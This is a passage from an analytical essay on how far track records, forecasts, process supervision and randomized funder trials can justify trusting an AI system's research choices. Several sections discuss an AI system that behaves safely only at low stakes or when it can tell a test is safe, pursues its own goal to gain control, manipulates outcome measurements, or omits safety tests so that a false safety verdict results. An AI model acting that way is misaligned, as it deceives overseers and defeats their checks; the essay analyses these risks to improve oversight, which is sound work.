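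The comparison can't fully isolate the effect of HHMI's patience, because HHMI also funded its scientists generously and its selection committees may have seen promise that doesn't show up in publication data. The blog Nintil calls the effect perhaps too good to be true. It also notes that HHMI funds a narrow elite and that Azoulay is unsure how far HHMI's approach could be extended. The study measures success by citations, so it relies on a proxy too.

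This approach is hard to apply to an AI system that the developer replaces every six months, because the system, unlike an HHMI scientist, will have been replaced by the time the results come in. The closest equivalent to the scientist is the developer, whose methods may stay similar over many versions. If a developer's systems from five to ten years ago chose research well, that is some reason to trust its next one, though a weaker reason than a record of the system's own choices.

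Waiting longer to judge research choices also doesn't help the developer train the system in the meantime. A scientist who expects a lenient review can start taking risks immediately, but a system trained on outcomes can't learn from results that don't exist yet. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith points out that such long-term training signals are scarce as well as slow.

### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

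The laboratory could ask its system for the probability that a project will succeed, but this helps only if forecasts made years ahead can be accurate, and there is little historical evidence on whether they can. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, looked at old forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too vague to score. Others were precise but hard to check, and few came with probabilities.

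One useful set exists because Tetlock, who later helped run the Good Judgment Project, asked for probabilities in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters judged which countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged which borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored the answers once the last questions had come due in 2022. These are average Brier scores, so lower is better:

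| Questions | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always stating the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the other forecasters, while specialists in border disputes had no advantage. Both groups were still more accurate than the baseline in the last column, which uses frequencies that nobody could have known beforehand. Errors grew over longer periods on both topics, but 2.5 times as fast for border disputes, where specialists had no advantage even on short forecasts. The laboratory therefore has a reason to test its system on shorter forecasts first, because a system with no advantage over one year probably won't have one over ten.

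The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Of the countries on the list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan did so in the same month, so even after years of waiting, the forecasters' successes depend on very few separate events. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

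One check on long-range forecasts doesn't require any waiting. If the chance of an event in one period is f, and stays the same in each of T independent periods, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A system that gives a breakthrough a 10% chance in each five-year period should give it a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance over 25 years. A system that answers 50% has just added the five chances, and one that answers 10% has ignored the longer period. A forecast can pass this consistency check and still be inaccurate.

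### Predicting what other forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasts before anyone knows the result, by rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, this might work because if several teams can't coordinate, and each expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious choice for all of them.

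To test this, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different kinds of reward, using questions whose answers would later be known. Forecasters rewarded for predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the actual outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using the method for long-range scenarios and for judging which explanations are insightful. It can also apply to questions that will never be resolved, such as how a project the laboratory rejected would have turned out.

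However, the experiment doesn't show that the method works when nobody knows much. On questions like those about borders, forecasters may agree because they share the same mistaken assumptions.

The method also penalizes a forecaster who knows something the others don't. Suppose everyone else gives a research direction a 10% chance because textbooks describe it as unpromising, but the laboratory's system has good evidence that the chance is 60%. If the penalty is the squared gap from the others' forecast, the system loses 0.25 points for forecasting 60% and nothing for forecasting 10%. It would learn to withhold the disagreements that make it worth consulting. Using several copies of the same AI system wouldn't help, because they could predict one another's forecasts almost perfectly whether or not those forecasts were right.

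### Research whose result nobody can safely observe

Waiting may not help at all in alignment research. The result that matters is whether a powerful AI system behaves as intended when it could do serious harm, and nobody can safely test that directly. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that slow results take away the usual remedy for bad judgment, which is later work that exposes the mistake. Scientists have often been wrong for a long time before being corrected. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the ether, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. That mistake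 did little harm in the meantime. But if researchers wrongly conclude that an AI system is safe, the developer may release it before anyone discovers the error. Research on making AI more capable is easier to correct, because a developer can train a model, test it, change the method and try again.

The argument requires only that someone, human or AI, has to make judgments that people are bad at checking. It applies even if no AI system sabotages the research. One such judgment is how to combine evidence. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they all miss the flaw when it is false, that chance rises to about 1 in 10, even if every study was carried out correctly.

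Another is steering a body of research, which means judging which directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. This is the laboratory's ranking problem on a larger scale. People can examine each direction a system recommends, but noticing a good one it left out is much harder. An AI system could therefore build a long record of successful experiments while neglecting the question that matters most for safety.

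Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can check much of alignment research in the same way as other science. In one study he cites, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned more generally. Other researchers can repeat such an experiment, propose a different explanation and test it, and they can work faster than most biologists because the experiments run on computers. He worries more about conceptual work, such as developing theories of agency or overall safety strategies.

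He argues that AI systems could do a great deal of the checkable work first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. He suggests several experiments:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with its help.
- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.
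- Train a system on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to learn how it might do on problems they can't check.

The two sides disagree about what the last experiment could show. If a system trained on problems of difficulty 1 also does well at difficulty 2, Carlsmith would count this as evidence about difficulty 3. The Institute's researchers reply that nobody can directly measure whether the skill carries over to tasks whose answers nobody can evaluate. They don't think such evidence is worthless, since they also recommend experiments on finished research with known answers. But before anyone relies on it, they want a much better theory of when skills carry over, or better ways to check the hard tasks. Carlsmith accepts that the evidence could mislead if a system deliberately behaves well during tests, and that a mistake about safety may leave no chance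 to try again.

Carlsmith's argument is convincing for choosing individual experiments, because people can compare the choices with results. It is less convincing for setting the direction of a whole field. Testing a system on finished research can show whether it would have picked the directions that succeeded, but not what the neglected directions would have produced.

### Supervising the process

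If the result comes too late or never comes, people can still judge how the system makes its choices. Ought, a research organization that built an AI research assistant, argues for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. It wants developers to divide a long task into steps that people understand, then train the system on how well it does each step. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, even without a record of earlier telescopes just like it, because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them.

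Ought describes how someone might decide whether to take iron supplements. They would make the question precise, search for studies, discard any that have an unsuitable population or a high risk of bias, and summarize the rest. A person can check each step without waiting to see what the supplements do. The laboratory could similarly have its system answer separate questions about a five-year project, such as whether anyone has tried it, what it would cost and which early result would show that it had failed.

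The steps in Ought's design produce the answer, unlike an explanation that an opaque system writes after it has chosen. Ought also expects this approach to be safer in the long run, because a capable system rewarded for measured outcomes may find it easier to manipulate the measurements than to do the work.

This approach may produce worse choices, though. Ought concedes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole on final results have overtaken those built from separate, structured parts. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to predict which research idea would win, the version that gave no reasons was far more accurate than those trained to reason first. However, their experiment did not include the supervision of individual steps that Ought proposes.

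Research is also harder to divide into reliable steps than building a telescope. Engineers can test a telescope's parts before launch, but nobody has an equally good theory of which ideas lead to discoveries. Even if the task is divided up, the system has to estimate at some point how much new work a project would make possible, and people can't check that estimate until years later. Dividing up the task does make it clear where that uncertain estimate is needed.

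Ought also describes a compromise, using the example of a system that advises a business. The system learns to imitate decisions that look good to people beforehand, and uses predictions of long-term results only to choose between options that look about equally good. The laboratory's staff could likewise shortlist ten long projects and let the system pick five. They would then have reasons for every project they ran, but a proposal they all ranked near the bottom would never reach the system.

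## Can a clean record rule out a rare disaster?

The staff can usually say that none of the system's choices has ended in disaster, even when they can't yet say how valuable those choices were. But a clean record rules out only the disasters that would probably have happened by now. It is much weaker evidence against *tail risk*, a small chance of a very large loss.

### The rule of three

If each choice has a chance p of causing a disaster, and the choices are independent, the chance that n choices in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

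(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many surgeons were reporting keyhole operations without any deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations and never cut a bile duct by mistake can't rule out a 3% chance of cutting one in the next. The approximation works for records of more than about 30 cases.

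After 300 clean choices, the upper limit on the chance of a disaster from the laboratory's system is 1% per choice. The true chance may be far lower, or zero, but the record can't show that. If a disaster does 1,000 times as much harm as an average choice does good, a 1% chance means an expected loss per choice of ten times the average gain. The system does more good than harm on average only if the chance is below about 1 in 1,000, and confirming that takes 3,000 clean choices, or 50 years at five a month.

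Only choices that could have caused a disaster count toward the 300. If 290 were harmless experiments on data cleaning, the record includes only ten hazardous choices, and the upper limit on their disaster rate is 26%. A choice also doesn't count as clean until any harm has had time to appear.

### What software engineers found

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. If engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

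Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. Researchers had measured one program's failure rate after each of six repairs. Butler and Finelli assumed that the rate would keep falling in the same way, and calculated that the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that acts rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. The laboratory's system fits this description, since it makes five choices a month but could rank thousands of invented proposals overnight. However, someone would have to know which of those proposals would end in disaster. Butler and Finelli note that even for ordinary software, checking an answer often takes longer than producing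 it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an engineer should believe after a test without failures. If the engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the program has run for t₀ hours, then

chance of running another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If an engineer starts out knowing nothing about a program's reliability, and it then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the engineer can give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 hours but only a 0.1% chance of running for another million. Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody starts out quite so ignorant. But they also show what an engineer would have to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours, that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million more. In one of their examples, the engineer already gave it a 46%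 chance before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

Most of the confidence must therefore come from other evidence. A developer's earlier successes help a little. If the developer's first n products were all safe, and nothing else is known about its methods, the chance that the next one is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe versions of a research chooser, the eleventh still has a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe.

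Knowing how a system works can add much more evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a method for self-driving cars, called conservative Bayesian inference, that combines a partial belief about the failure rate with the record. The assessor states only the belief they can defend, and the method assumes the worst about everything else.

Suppose the laboratory's staff have good reasons, apart from the record, to be 90% confident that the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000 per choice. They want to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000. In the worst case that fits their belief, there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just over 1 in 1,000. About 830 clean choices would then be enough, instead of 3,000. If they start only 80% confident, they would need about 1,730.

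An opaque system gives the staff few such reasons. For a simple program, engineers can sometimes argue from the design that it contains no faults. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call this evidence for a "probability of perfection". It matters because a perfect program never fails, however long it runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rules out that argument for self-driving cars because their software depends on imperfect machine learning. The argument fails for the same reason for a system that learned to rank research proposals.

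### How to look skilled by taking tail risk

So far we have assumed that the chance of disaster is unrelated to the chooser's successes. But in finance, managers can produce successes by accepting a risk of disaster.

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, imagine a manager called Oz who starts a fund with $100 million. He sells about 111 bets, each of which pays the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens that year. The fair price is $100,000 each, so he collects $11.1 million and now holds enough to pay every buyer. Nine times out of ten the event doesn't happen, and the fund has gained 11.1%. Otherwise he pays out everything. Leaving aside interest, the average result is

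0.9 × 1.111 + 0.1 × 0 = 1

so the fund gains nothing on average. Yet the chance of five good years in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and after five good years the fund has grown by 69%. With interest and the usual hedge fund fees, Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million from his investors over that time.

Foster and Young prove that someone with no skill can mimic any record this way. If a skilled manager's fund grows to M times what a benchmark investment would have returned, the mimic has a 1/M chance of producing the same yearly results. Tail risk can therefore explain a good record much more easily than an extraordinary one. A mimic has a 50% chance of matching a fund that ends up worth twice the benchmark. Medallion's returns, compounded, would have turned $100 into about 209,000 times as much as the US stock market did, so a mimic would match them about once in 209,000 attempts.

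The mimic doesn't have to be dishonest. Foster and Young point out that managers who wrongly believe in their own skill do as much harm to investors as con artists do. An AI developer could select for tail risk without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer compares 100 versions of a research chooser over 60 choices each. Fifty are careful and gain half a unit per choice. The other fifty are reckless. They gain 1 unit on 99% of choices and lose 99 units on the rest, which averages to zero. After 60 choices, about 27 of the reckless versions have had no disaster and gained 60 units each, while the careful versions have gained 30 each. The developer keeps one of the top scorers, all of which are reckless.

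The tests that separate skill from luck would also favor the reckless versions, whose hit rate is 99%. A heavier penalty for disasters wouldn't change the ranking of the 27, because none of them has had one yet. Foster and Young's later paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, similarly finds that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their returns alone. Postponing bonuses or taking them back after losses won't stop the abuse, it finds, unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies.

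### A fund that sold crash insurance

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, built a record of this kind from real market prices. His invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners, in effect insures others against a crash by selling put options on the S&P 500 that pay the buyer if the index falls more than about 7% within at most three months.

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
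|---|---|---|
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

A Sharpe ratio of 1.94 over eight years gives a t-statistic of about 5.5, far above the usual threshold of 1.96, even though the strategy needs no skill. The fund lost almost a third of its value in August and September 1998, which was a warning. But it gained 27% in October and finished the year up 87%, so an investor who looked only at yearly results would have seen no trouble. The formula for minimum track record length allows for lopsided returns, but it has to estimate how lopsided they are from the record, and a record that ends before the first crash doesn't show how bad a crash would be.

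Investors could spot the danger in this simple version by looking at the fund's trades. Lo then describes a second fund that takes on the same kind of risk by buying and selling ordinary shares in varying amounts. Someone who read its weekly holdings in one company would see a manager who buys when the price falls and sells when it rises, which looks sensible. The danger would be even harder to spot across 500 such lists. Likewise, a laboratory could log every experiment its system picks and still not see what those picks put at risk.

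Investors can't realistically wait for enough data to measure the risk of a rare crash. Lo calculates that an investor would need 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years of results to estimate a 5% yearly chance of a crash with a standard error of 1 percentage point.

Real hedge funds also appear to earn money this way. Jiang and Kelly (2012), in *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, studied more than 6,000 funds from 1994 to 2009. The funds that suffered most when crash risk rose earned on average over 6% a year more than those that suffered least. Without a crash in the record, that extra return would look like skill. They also found that each 1% a fund lost in the 1998 crisis predicted a further 0.56% loss in the 2007–2008 crisis. A record that includes one bad period may therefore reveal more about tail risk than a much longer record of calm years. Near misses at the laboratory are worth recording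 for the same reason.

### Scores that barely register rare events

The laboratory could ask its system to estimate each proposal's chance of disaster and then score the estimates. The Brier score is badly suited to this because its expected penalty for a wrong estimate depends on the absolute gap between the estimate and the true chance. If the true chance is 1% and the system estimates 0.1%, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but its expected score worsens by only (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081. An estimate of 50.9% when the true chance is 50% would worsen the score by the same amount.

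The *logarithmic score* uses the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It depends on relative differences, so a tenfold error matters even when both probabilities are small. The table gives the expected penalty for a wrong forecast when the true chance is 1%. The two scores use different scales, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Stated chance | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
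|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000100 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9% | 0.000081 | 0.0026 |
| 3% | 0.000400 | 0.0092 |

By the Brier score, a system that says disaster is impossible does better than one that says 3%. The score is still strictly proper, so it rewards honest forecasts, as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains. *The problem with the Brier score* therefore goes too far when it concludes from examples like this that nobody should trust the score to pick the better of two forecasts. The Brier and logarithmic scores disagree only about which wrong answers are worse. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score for distinguishing very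 low probabilities from extremely low ones, which a laboratory worried about disasters needs to do.

Even the better score can't make up for missing evidence. Each time a choice leads to no disaster, both scores give a better result to the system that said 0.1% than to the one that correctly said 1%. In a year of 60 choices, there is a 55% chance that no disaster occurs, in which case the overconfident system finishes ahead. A disaster that year would reverse the order, but only after the laboratory had suffered the harm.

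### Which research choices could cause a disaster?

At worst, most of the laboratory's choices waste money. In the earlier example, a failed project costs 2 units no matter how the system picked it. The experiment limits the loss, so the staff can rely on the record for the average gain, the only thing it measures well.

Other choices have no such limit:

- In biology, a project that makes a virus spread more easily could start an outbreak after an accident, or its published methods could help someone start one deliberately.
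- In AI, an experiment might train a model to break into computers or reward it for evading its monitors. The model could then do damage outside the experiment.
- A safety verdict can be wrong. If a laboratory declares a dangerous model safe, the harm comes later, when people use it.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies a standard engineering definition: a system is safety-critical if its failure could kill people or significantly damage property. The most advanced AI models meet that definition in some uses. A system that makes research choices meets it when it picks projects that could cause such harm, but not when it picks among ways of cleaning data.

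The staff can do much of this sorting without knowing the system's reasons, because they understand the proposals. Safety verdicts are the easiest to misclassify. A system that decides which safety tests to run first can contribute to a false verdict if it keeps leaving out the test that would have exposed a flaw. This risk is easy to miss because no single test can hurt anyone. The staff therefore have to consider how people will use the results as well as what could go wrong during the experiment. They will sometimes misjudge the experiment too. For example, training a model to write insecure code turned out to affect its behavior far beyond programming.

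### When good behavior depends on the stakes

Even a very long record of harmless choices fails as evidence if the chooser behaves well only while little is at stake. A record distinguishes between two explanations only if one of them makes the record more likely:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this record if the chooser is always safe) / (chance of this record if it is safe only at low stakes)

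If a system that is safe at any stakes and one that is safe only at low stakes would both make 300 low-stakes choices without a disaster, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the clean record doesn't change the odds between them. Someone who started with a 5% suspicion that the system is safe only at low stakes should have the same suspicion after 300 or even 3,000 clean low-stakes choices.

The suspicion can even grow. Suppose a well-meaning system makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 choices, while a system that is careful to earn trust makes none. The chance of 300 clean choices is then 74% for the first and 100% for the second, and the suspicion rises from 5% to 6.6%. (Madoff's returns were suspicious partly because they were so steady.)

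A system could end up like this in two ways, and its record would look the same in both. It might pursue a goal of its own and behave well as long as that helps it gain more control. Or it might have no such plan but have learned to behave well only where the staff check everything, because training never rewarded good behavior anywhere else.

With most kinds of distribution shift, the laboratory can test the system on a few of the new cases. Here a safe test doesn't help if the system can tell that the test is safe, and a test with real stakes risks the disaster itself. Gradually expanding the system's use has the same problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method of introducing self-driving cars in stages, which limits early damage while evidence from safe driving accumulates. This is reasonable for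 cars because a fault in the braking software doesn't depend on how much the company trusts it. If the behavior of the laboratory's system does depend on how much it is trusted, success at each stage is evidence only about that stage.

If the system can't tell high stakes from low ones, the 300 choices are a fair sample of its behavior, and the inference from the record is as strong as before. The record alone can't show that the system is unable to tell them apart, so evidence for this would have to come from how the developer trained the system, what information it receives, or what researchers can learn about its internal workings.

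### Explanations can miss disasters too

A defender of track records can reply that explanations don't rule out rare disasters either. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose team included two Nobel laureates, could explain its trades well. It looked for similar securities whose prices had temporarily moved apart and bet that the gap would close. Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* reports that the fund returned 20%, 43%, 41% and 17% in its first four years. Each trade earned little, so by the end of 1997 the fund had borrowed about $30 for every $1 of its own. A fall of just over 3% in the value of its holdings would have wiped it out.

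After Russia's default in August 1998, investors rushed to safer assets, and almost every gap the fund had bet would narrow grew wider. The fund lost 44% of its value that month. In September, fourteen banks and brokerage firms put in $3.6 billion to prevent a collapse. The fund's plausible explanation and good record did not protect it from so many trades failing together.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a mathematical proof can contain a mistake, and that it applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. AI developers are now adopting the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965. *Assessing confidence in frontier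 AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that some doubt will remain in a typical safety case even when evidence supports many parts of it very well.

The reply is correct, but a record and an explanation still aren't interchangeable, because they help detect different flaws. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the laboratory's system has a hidden flaw. If the flaw would cause a disaster once in 100 choices, 300 clean choices reduce that chance to about 0.5%. If the flaw would cause a disaster once in 10,000 choices, they reduce it only to 9.7%. Suppose instead that experts who could follow the system's reasoning would find the flaw half the time. If they look and find nothing, the 10% falls to 5.3%, however rarely the flaw causes harm. The experts could also find the flaw before anyone is hurt, as Caruana's colleagues did when they read the rule about asthma.

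For the rarest disasters, even both kinds of evidence together may not be enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that did not allow engineers to assume a failure rate lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however good the evidence. A plant that needed to be safer had to have separate protection that would work even if the software failed.

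## What safeguards can replace an explanation?

A research funder that relies on unexplained choices can arrange its grants so that a bad choice does limited damage and always shows up in the record.

### A procedure for a research funder

Suppose a funder awards 200 grants a year, each worth £100,000, and lets an AI system choose the recipients of 20 of them for reasons nobody can follow. The funder could take seven steps to limit its reliance on the system and decide whether to expand the system's role.

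1. Remove dangerous proposals first. A separate committee reviews anything that could do irreversible damage, without seeing how the system ranked it, and the system chooses only from what remains. A clean record is no substitute for this step, because it can't rule out a rare disaster.
2. Write down each choice and its predicted result before making the award. The file includes the full ranking, the model's version and instructions, the probability of success, and what will count as success by what date. If the system gives 50 projects a 20% chance each, about ten should succeed. Fewer than five or more than fifteen would be a sign that its probabilities are wrong.
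3. Cap the money, both per grant and in total. If results take three years, the funder will have committed £6 million to 60 of the system's picks by the time it can score the first one. A limit of £100,000 per grant does nothing about that, so the funder also needs a limit on awards still waiting for a result.
4. Have someone else score the results. The assessors should have no stake in the system and shouldn't know which projects it picked.
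5. Count every award, including abandoned projects. If 10 of 50 picks succeed, 25 fail and researchers abandon 15, the success rate is 20%. Leaving out the abandoned ones raises it to 29%.
6. Decide beforehand which results will end the arrangement. For example, the funder could stop if five or fewer of the first 50 picks succeed. A system with a true success rate of 20% would fail this test about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would fail it about 62% of the time. The funder should also fix the date of the test, since repeated checks give a good system more chances to fail through bad luck.
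7. Restart the record when the model changes. The old record may be a reason to try the new version, but the new version begins with the original 20 places and has to pass the same test.

The last step is awkward if the developer replaces the model every six months, because each version makes only ten picks and the test requires 50. The funder would have to keep using one version for the whole trial, even after better ones came out.

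The fifth step is hard because funders often don't record failure. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation of 1000 Ideas, an Austrian program for risky projects. About a quarter of the award-holders said their projects had not met their original aims. Some of those projects still produced new methods or collaborations. Most monitoring systems count publications and citations, so they miss the failures and what researchers learned from them.

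Much of this procedure is ordinary good practice for experiments. In *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders*, Stafford (2026) asks for a design that can show cause and effect, an outcome and analysis plan declared in advance, and a commitment to share the results whatever they are.

### Comparing AI, people and a lottery

A randomized comparison can show whether a panel of experts, or a random draw, would have done as well as the system with the same money, which even a complete record of the system's picks doesn't show.

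Reviewers first remove unsound or dangerous proposals. The funder then divides the rest at random into three equal pools. The AI system picks the fifth of the first pool that it judges best, a panel does the same for the second, and a lottery draws a fifth of the third. Because the pools are random, a clear difference in results is evidence that one way of choosing works better.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each arm needs about

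n ≈ 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

funded projects. To tell 20% from 10%, that is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01, or about 200 per arm and 600 in all. If each arm funds one proposal in five, the funder needs 3,000 fundable proposals. Telling 15% from 10% would take about 680 projects per arm. A funder that wants to compare every arm with every other, and to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, needs about 260 per arm even for the larger difference.

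The lottery shows whether the AI system and the panel choose better than chance. It also funds some proposals that both would have rejected, which is one of the few ways to learn how such proposals turn out, since an ordinary record leaves them out. The panel may not beat the lottery by much. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* (Bulla and Mikula, 2026) reports that only about 5% of proposals now fall below a 70% quality threshold, down from about 20% in previous years. Bulla and Mikula argue that AI-assisted writing has separated a proposal's form from its scientific substance. An AI system that reads the same polished text could also have trouble telling proposals apart.

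A funder that mainly wants to compare the AI system with the panel can run a smaller trial. Both rank the same pool, and the funder compares only the picks on which they differ. Suppose half of their picks are the same. Shared picks add equally to both results, so a gap of 10 points overall means a gap of 20 points among the disputed picks, say 25% against 5%. Detecting that takes only about 46 disputed picks from each side. With the 46 shared picks, the total is 138 projects instead of 400. A laboratory that runs five experiments a month would finish in a little over two years instead of almost seven.

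### Who could afford the full trial?

Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, estimated the size and length of a trial comparing a lottery with a committee for a British health research program. To have a 90% chance of detecting a moderate difference in benefit to patients (0.4 standard deviations), the trial would need 132 funded studies per arm. If one application in five wins funding, that requires 1,320 applications. At 180 suitable applications a year, awarding the grants would take 7.3 years, and the final results would arrive in about year 17 at the earliest.

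Running the trial might cost only about £1 million, because the funder would have awarded the grants anyway. Even with the grants included, the total is modest if they are small. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, offers £10,000 grants in one program, so 600 of them would come to £6 million. Grants in the Austrian program range from €50,000 to €175,000, so 600 would come to between €30 million and €105 million. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder, spends more than £8 billion a year. Even if its grants averaged £500,000, 600 of them would take less than 4% of one year's budget.

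The less visible loss is the research that the weaker arms fail to produce. If 20% of the panel's picks succeed and only 10% of the lottery's do, the 200 lottery grants yield 20 fewer successes than 200 panel picks would have.

AI companies could get an answer sooner than any of these funders. Experiments in the collection from Amazon and its university partners average 66 hours each. At that length, 600 machine-learning experiments would take about 40,000 hours on a high-end chip and cost about $120,000, assuming $3 an hour. A large company could run them within weeks. But the answer would apply to short experiments with a measurable score, where AI systems already have their best record, and not to the long projects that public funders support.

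### What funders have tried so far

Existing trials cover only parts of this design. In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand began drawing lots among applicants whom reviewers had short-listed. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used the draw to compare winners with losers in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years, and the Health Economics Research Centre quotes their colleague Philip Clarke calling the results inconclusive. A larger trial of this kind could show whether funding helps researchers, but not whether a lottery chooses better projects than a panel, since both groups would have passed the same review.

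Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small grants by lottery among applications that meet a quality threshold. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that many more scholars from ethnic minority backgrounds have since applied and won. The Academy is analyzing the trial with Clarke and Adrian Barnett. The evidence so far covers who receives the grants but not what they discover with the money.

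In Austria, Vingre found that the lottery weakened the link between funding and applicants' past citations, while signs of novelty mattered more. Citations to the funded work also varied more than under the same agency's conventional grants. A funder of risky research would hope for these results, but the two programs also differ in grant size, grant length and the kind of project they invite, so the lottery may not fully explain them.

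Most tests of AI selection compare the system's choices with decisions people have already made. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system that ranks proposals by comparing them two at a time in more than a thousand matches. On over 200 past applications, it was about as good as generalist reviewers at spotting those the organization had eventually funded. It cost roughly $200 per round, compared with $3,000 for the usual process. UKRI announced a similar test, comparing AI's conclusions about past applications with the actual decisions, as part of measures that began in October 2026.

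These tests are cheap and put no applicant at risk, so they make sense as a first step. But nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have turned out, so the tests can't show whether the AI system was right to prefer one of them.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that assigned AI advice at random. At MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations, 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Both groups with AI advice did better than people working alone. Performance was measured against an expert panel's judgment, so the experiment doesn't show that the chosen innovations went on to succeed.

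### What do explanations add?

In the MIT Solve experiment, rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI system but didn't improve their decisions over the bare recommendation. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a newer version of the paper, only the bare recommendations improved decisions. Evaluators who read a rationale were especially likely to accept a mistaken rejection. This is a serious problem when choosing research, because a rejected project produces no result that could expose the mistake.

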